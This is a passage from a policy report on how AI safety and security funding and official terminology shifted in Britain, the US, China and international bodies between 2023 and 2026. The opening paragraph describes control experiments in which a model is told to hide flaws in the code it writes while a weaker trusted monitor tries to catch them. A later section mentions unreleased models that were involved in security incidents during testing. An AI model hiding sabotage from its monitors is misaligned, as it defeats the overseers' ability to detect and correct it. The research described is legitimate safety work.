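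According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the call is limited to research on how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers usually call these control and alignment. In a typical control experiment, one team instructs a capable model to hide a flaw in the code it writes. Another team tries to catch the flaw using a weaker model that they trust and a small number of human checks. The researchers then measure how many flaws get through and how much the precautions reduce useful work. This treats the model as the attacker, so it suits an institute named for security. A study of whether a bank's model turns down Black applicants more often would be hard to fit within the call, because it does not concern collective security in the ordinary sense.

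The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and accepted 60. By the time of the awards in February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Economists at Yale and MIT won funding to apply incentive theory to AI systems, and physicists at Stanford received it to make training outcomes easier to predict. LawZero was also funded, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sat on the fund's advisory board. The institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but the field is so small that the same few people advise funders, apply for grants and write government reports.

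The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. A later version of the project's website, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though other academic grants would follow. It gives no reason. The change came in the year when the UN's scientific panel and the British government were using the strongest language yet about control.

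On 24 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, increasing its earlier allocation by half. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £415 million for security out of £621 million in the wider package. The largest security item in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is £165 million for protection against biological threats. The package also includes £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on jobs, a subject that critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to take more seriously.

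### The American institute

Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Congress then allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain was spending. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A month after Donald Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) reported planned staff cuts at NIST. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said that the savings "would be trivial" and the harm to national security immense.

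In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent the US AI Safety Institute's outside research partners a new agreement. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from them, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and began assessing foreign systems.

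The partners' group kept "safety" in its name for another year. It is now called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST explained that the group's goals had expanded to include "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National (2026).

Congress seems to have paid little attention to this. For 2026 it again allowed the centre up to $10 million, the same ceiling as under the old name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. That amount is only a limit, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. The committee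 backed the bill unanimously, so testing dangerous models still had support from both parties even though "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington.

Fairness research did worse. In April 2025 the NSF began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. It ended more than a thousand, though courts later made it restore some. Many of the terminated grants had nothing to do with AI, but a researcher who had described a project on biased algorithms in terms of equity now had a strong reason to describe the next one differently.

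The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a similar division. It told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but it also recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Alignment researchers most want funding for these three subjects, among others, though the plan did not call the programme alignment research. Britain announced the Alignment Project a week later, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out.

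Science agencies in general were under pressure. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House promised the money in July 2026, while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge is 500 times the centre's annual ceiling.

### The network loses a word

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, following a plan that leaders had agreed at Seoul. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Together with private donors, they announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. Four months later, NIST removed that topic from its agreement with its partners. Part of the American contribution was to come through the foreign aid agency USAID,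 which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the group's methods but leaves out their purpose, which is safety. This let the American centre stay in a group whose old name it could no longer have used at home. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and Australia had announced its first AI Safety Institute just before the network was renamed.

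### Money tied to other words

Current AI, the public-interest fund that France launched in Paris, started with $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies including Google, and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years. It was unrelated to frontier risk. The initial pledges were about eleven times the size of the Alignment Project, whose grants the British institute has already awarded.

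On the day that governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Harris announced the pledge in London, and its aims included workers' rights and protection from discrimination. Critics who said that work on extreme risks was taking money from work on present harms had wealthy supporters too. Bristow and colleagues report that people who work on alignment dispute the imbalance, and on these figures neither group was short of money.

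Capacity-building has the most support in UN texts but the least dependable funding. The General Assembly asked for reports to be prepared without new funding. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked for ideas on voluntary financing, and Secretary-General António Guterres responded by proposing a Global Fund on AI. In New Delhi in February 2026 he set its target at $3 billion, but the declaration governments adopted there did not set up a fund. The £80 million AI for Development programme, which Britain and its partners announced at Bletchley, was far smaller but had named donors.

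Chinese state funding is hard to compare because ministries, provinces and universities all pay for research that might count as AI safety. Some calls use the international vocabulary. In December 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited proposals on generative AI, including work on aligning large models with values and safety requirements, with grants of around 500,000 yuan ($70,000). China's counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories. Beijing has spent much more on legally required content controls, through the companies that have to comply.

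Chinese and Western scientists have asked for far more spending on safety. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the October 2023 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which called on leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and on governments to fund academic work in at least the same proportion. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team within a year.

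| Funder | Date | Amount | What the money was for, in the funder's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | about $7m | Robust and beneficial AI |
| NSF and Amazon | 2019 | up to $20m | Fairness in AI |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy | 2023 | up to $20m | Safe learning-enabled systems |
| British research councils | June 2023 | £31m | Responsible AI |
| British government | October 2023 | about £0.4m | Fairness innovation |
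| Ten American foundations | November 2023 | more than $200m | AI in the public interest |
| AI Safety Institute, Britain | 2024 | £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | Systemic AI safety |
| French government and others | February 2025 | $400m | Public-interest AI |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | March 2025 | £5m | Preventing misuse; "oversight and control" |
| AI Security Institute and partners | July 2025 to February 2026 | £15m, rising to £27m | Risks "from misaligned AI systems" |
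| US Congress | 2026 | up to $10m | AI standards and innovation |
| UK Treasury | October 2026 | £120m | "Understanding AI capabilities and risks" |

### What researchers published

A grant may take two years to produce a paper, so changes in funding are slow to affect the number of papers published. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2024 that AI safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research, and that the annual number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, before the Bletchley summit. These figures depend a good deal on how safety research is defined, because a paper on why an image classifier fails in fog can count even if its authors never considered loss of control.

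Stanford University's AI Index counted 992 papers on responsible AI at the leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. Papers on security and safety nearly doubled between those years. Papers on fairness and bias also increased, but more slowly, so researchers kept working on fairness after diplomats stopped mentioning it. These increases came too soon after the first summits for their grants to explain much of them. A likelier cause is chatbots, which millions of people were using and anyone could try to break.

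AI safety and AI ethics also remain separate fields. A study by Roytburg and Miller of 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A funder that moves money from one field to the other is therefore mostly paying different people, and few researchers can get the redirected money just by relabelling their work.

### Did the wording move the money?

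Governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration responded to it differently, which suggests that the declaration did not drive their budgets. Twenty-eight countries endorsed it, but only nine were founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. Kenya was the only one of the nine that was not a rich country, and Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were among the endorsers that did not join as founders. Most of the countries that founded institutes already had an AI industry or a strong research base, and could afford the staff.

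Australia is the best counterexample. Its government signed the Seoul leaders' text on safety institutes in May 2024, when it had no such institute, and campaigners kept reminding ministers that they had signed. In November 2025 the government announced an institute with just under A$30 million. Signing the text probably helped, because it gave campaigners a promise to quote, although the announcement took eighteen months and the budget was modest.

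Summits also lead funders to announce money earlier, as with the systemic safety grants at Seoul, the public-interest fund at Paris and the synthetic content research at San Francisco. But in each case the host or its partners had decided on the money and the theme together, and would probably have spent some of it anyway.

In Britain, funding rose twice after official wording moved away from safety. The government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in February 2025, then gave the institute £240 million and funded the largest public programme on alignment. In February 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains neither "safety" nor "risk", and eight months later it added £120 million. In the United States the wording changed completely, but the funding ceiling stayed at $10 million.

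Elections explain the American wording better than any declaration does. NIST rewrote its agreement, and the NSF began cutting grants, within three months of Trump's return. The British change of name was more likely a response to the American election than to Britain's own. Kyle's government had already been in office for seven months, and he announced the new name three days after the Paris summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Labour had inherited the institute from the Conservatives and kept funding it.

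The larger sums in Britain followed changes in what AI systems did. The first £100 million came after ChatGPT. The £120 million came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as the background. The change of government may also explain the £120 million, because Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July 2026 and new governments often start new programmes. But his government could have funded other things instead, and the incidents help explain why it chose AI risks.

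Most likely, private money made the declarations' terms available, and new models and a host government's ambitions determined when diplomats used them. Open Philanthropy's grants helped to sustain the institute behind the 2023 definition of "frontier AI", and alignment had a vocabulary, a body of papers and a few hundred specialists because donors had paid for them since 2015. But those donors had been paying for eight years before any summit took up the subject. Foundations with other priorities were spending comparable or larger sums, yet "public interest" did not become the theme of a summit until France had its own reasons to choose it.

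Wording matters more in the documents officials use to choose between applicants than in international declarations. A research council can keep funding work on fairness even if a declaration omits it. But people who work on bias lose a source of funding when a grant call is limited to collective security or an agency tells its staff that equity is no longer a priority, and neither change depended on an international text.

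Money also shapes the wording of later documents. The British institute has spent three years and much of its budget testing models for signs that people could lose control of them, and in November 2026 it sent its conclusion to the government in a letter. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute has an interest in governments taking the danger it studies seriously, but it also has access to unreleased models that few outsiders can test.

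Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. The principles he listed include control, transparency, independent verification and maximising the benefits. If British officials write the first draft, it will include "control", and this time their own institute will have supplied the evidence.
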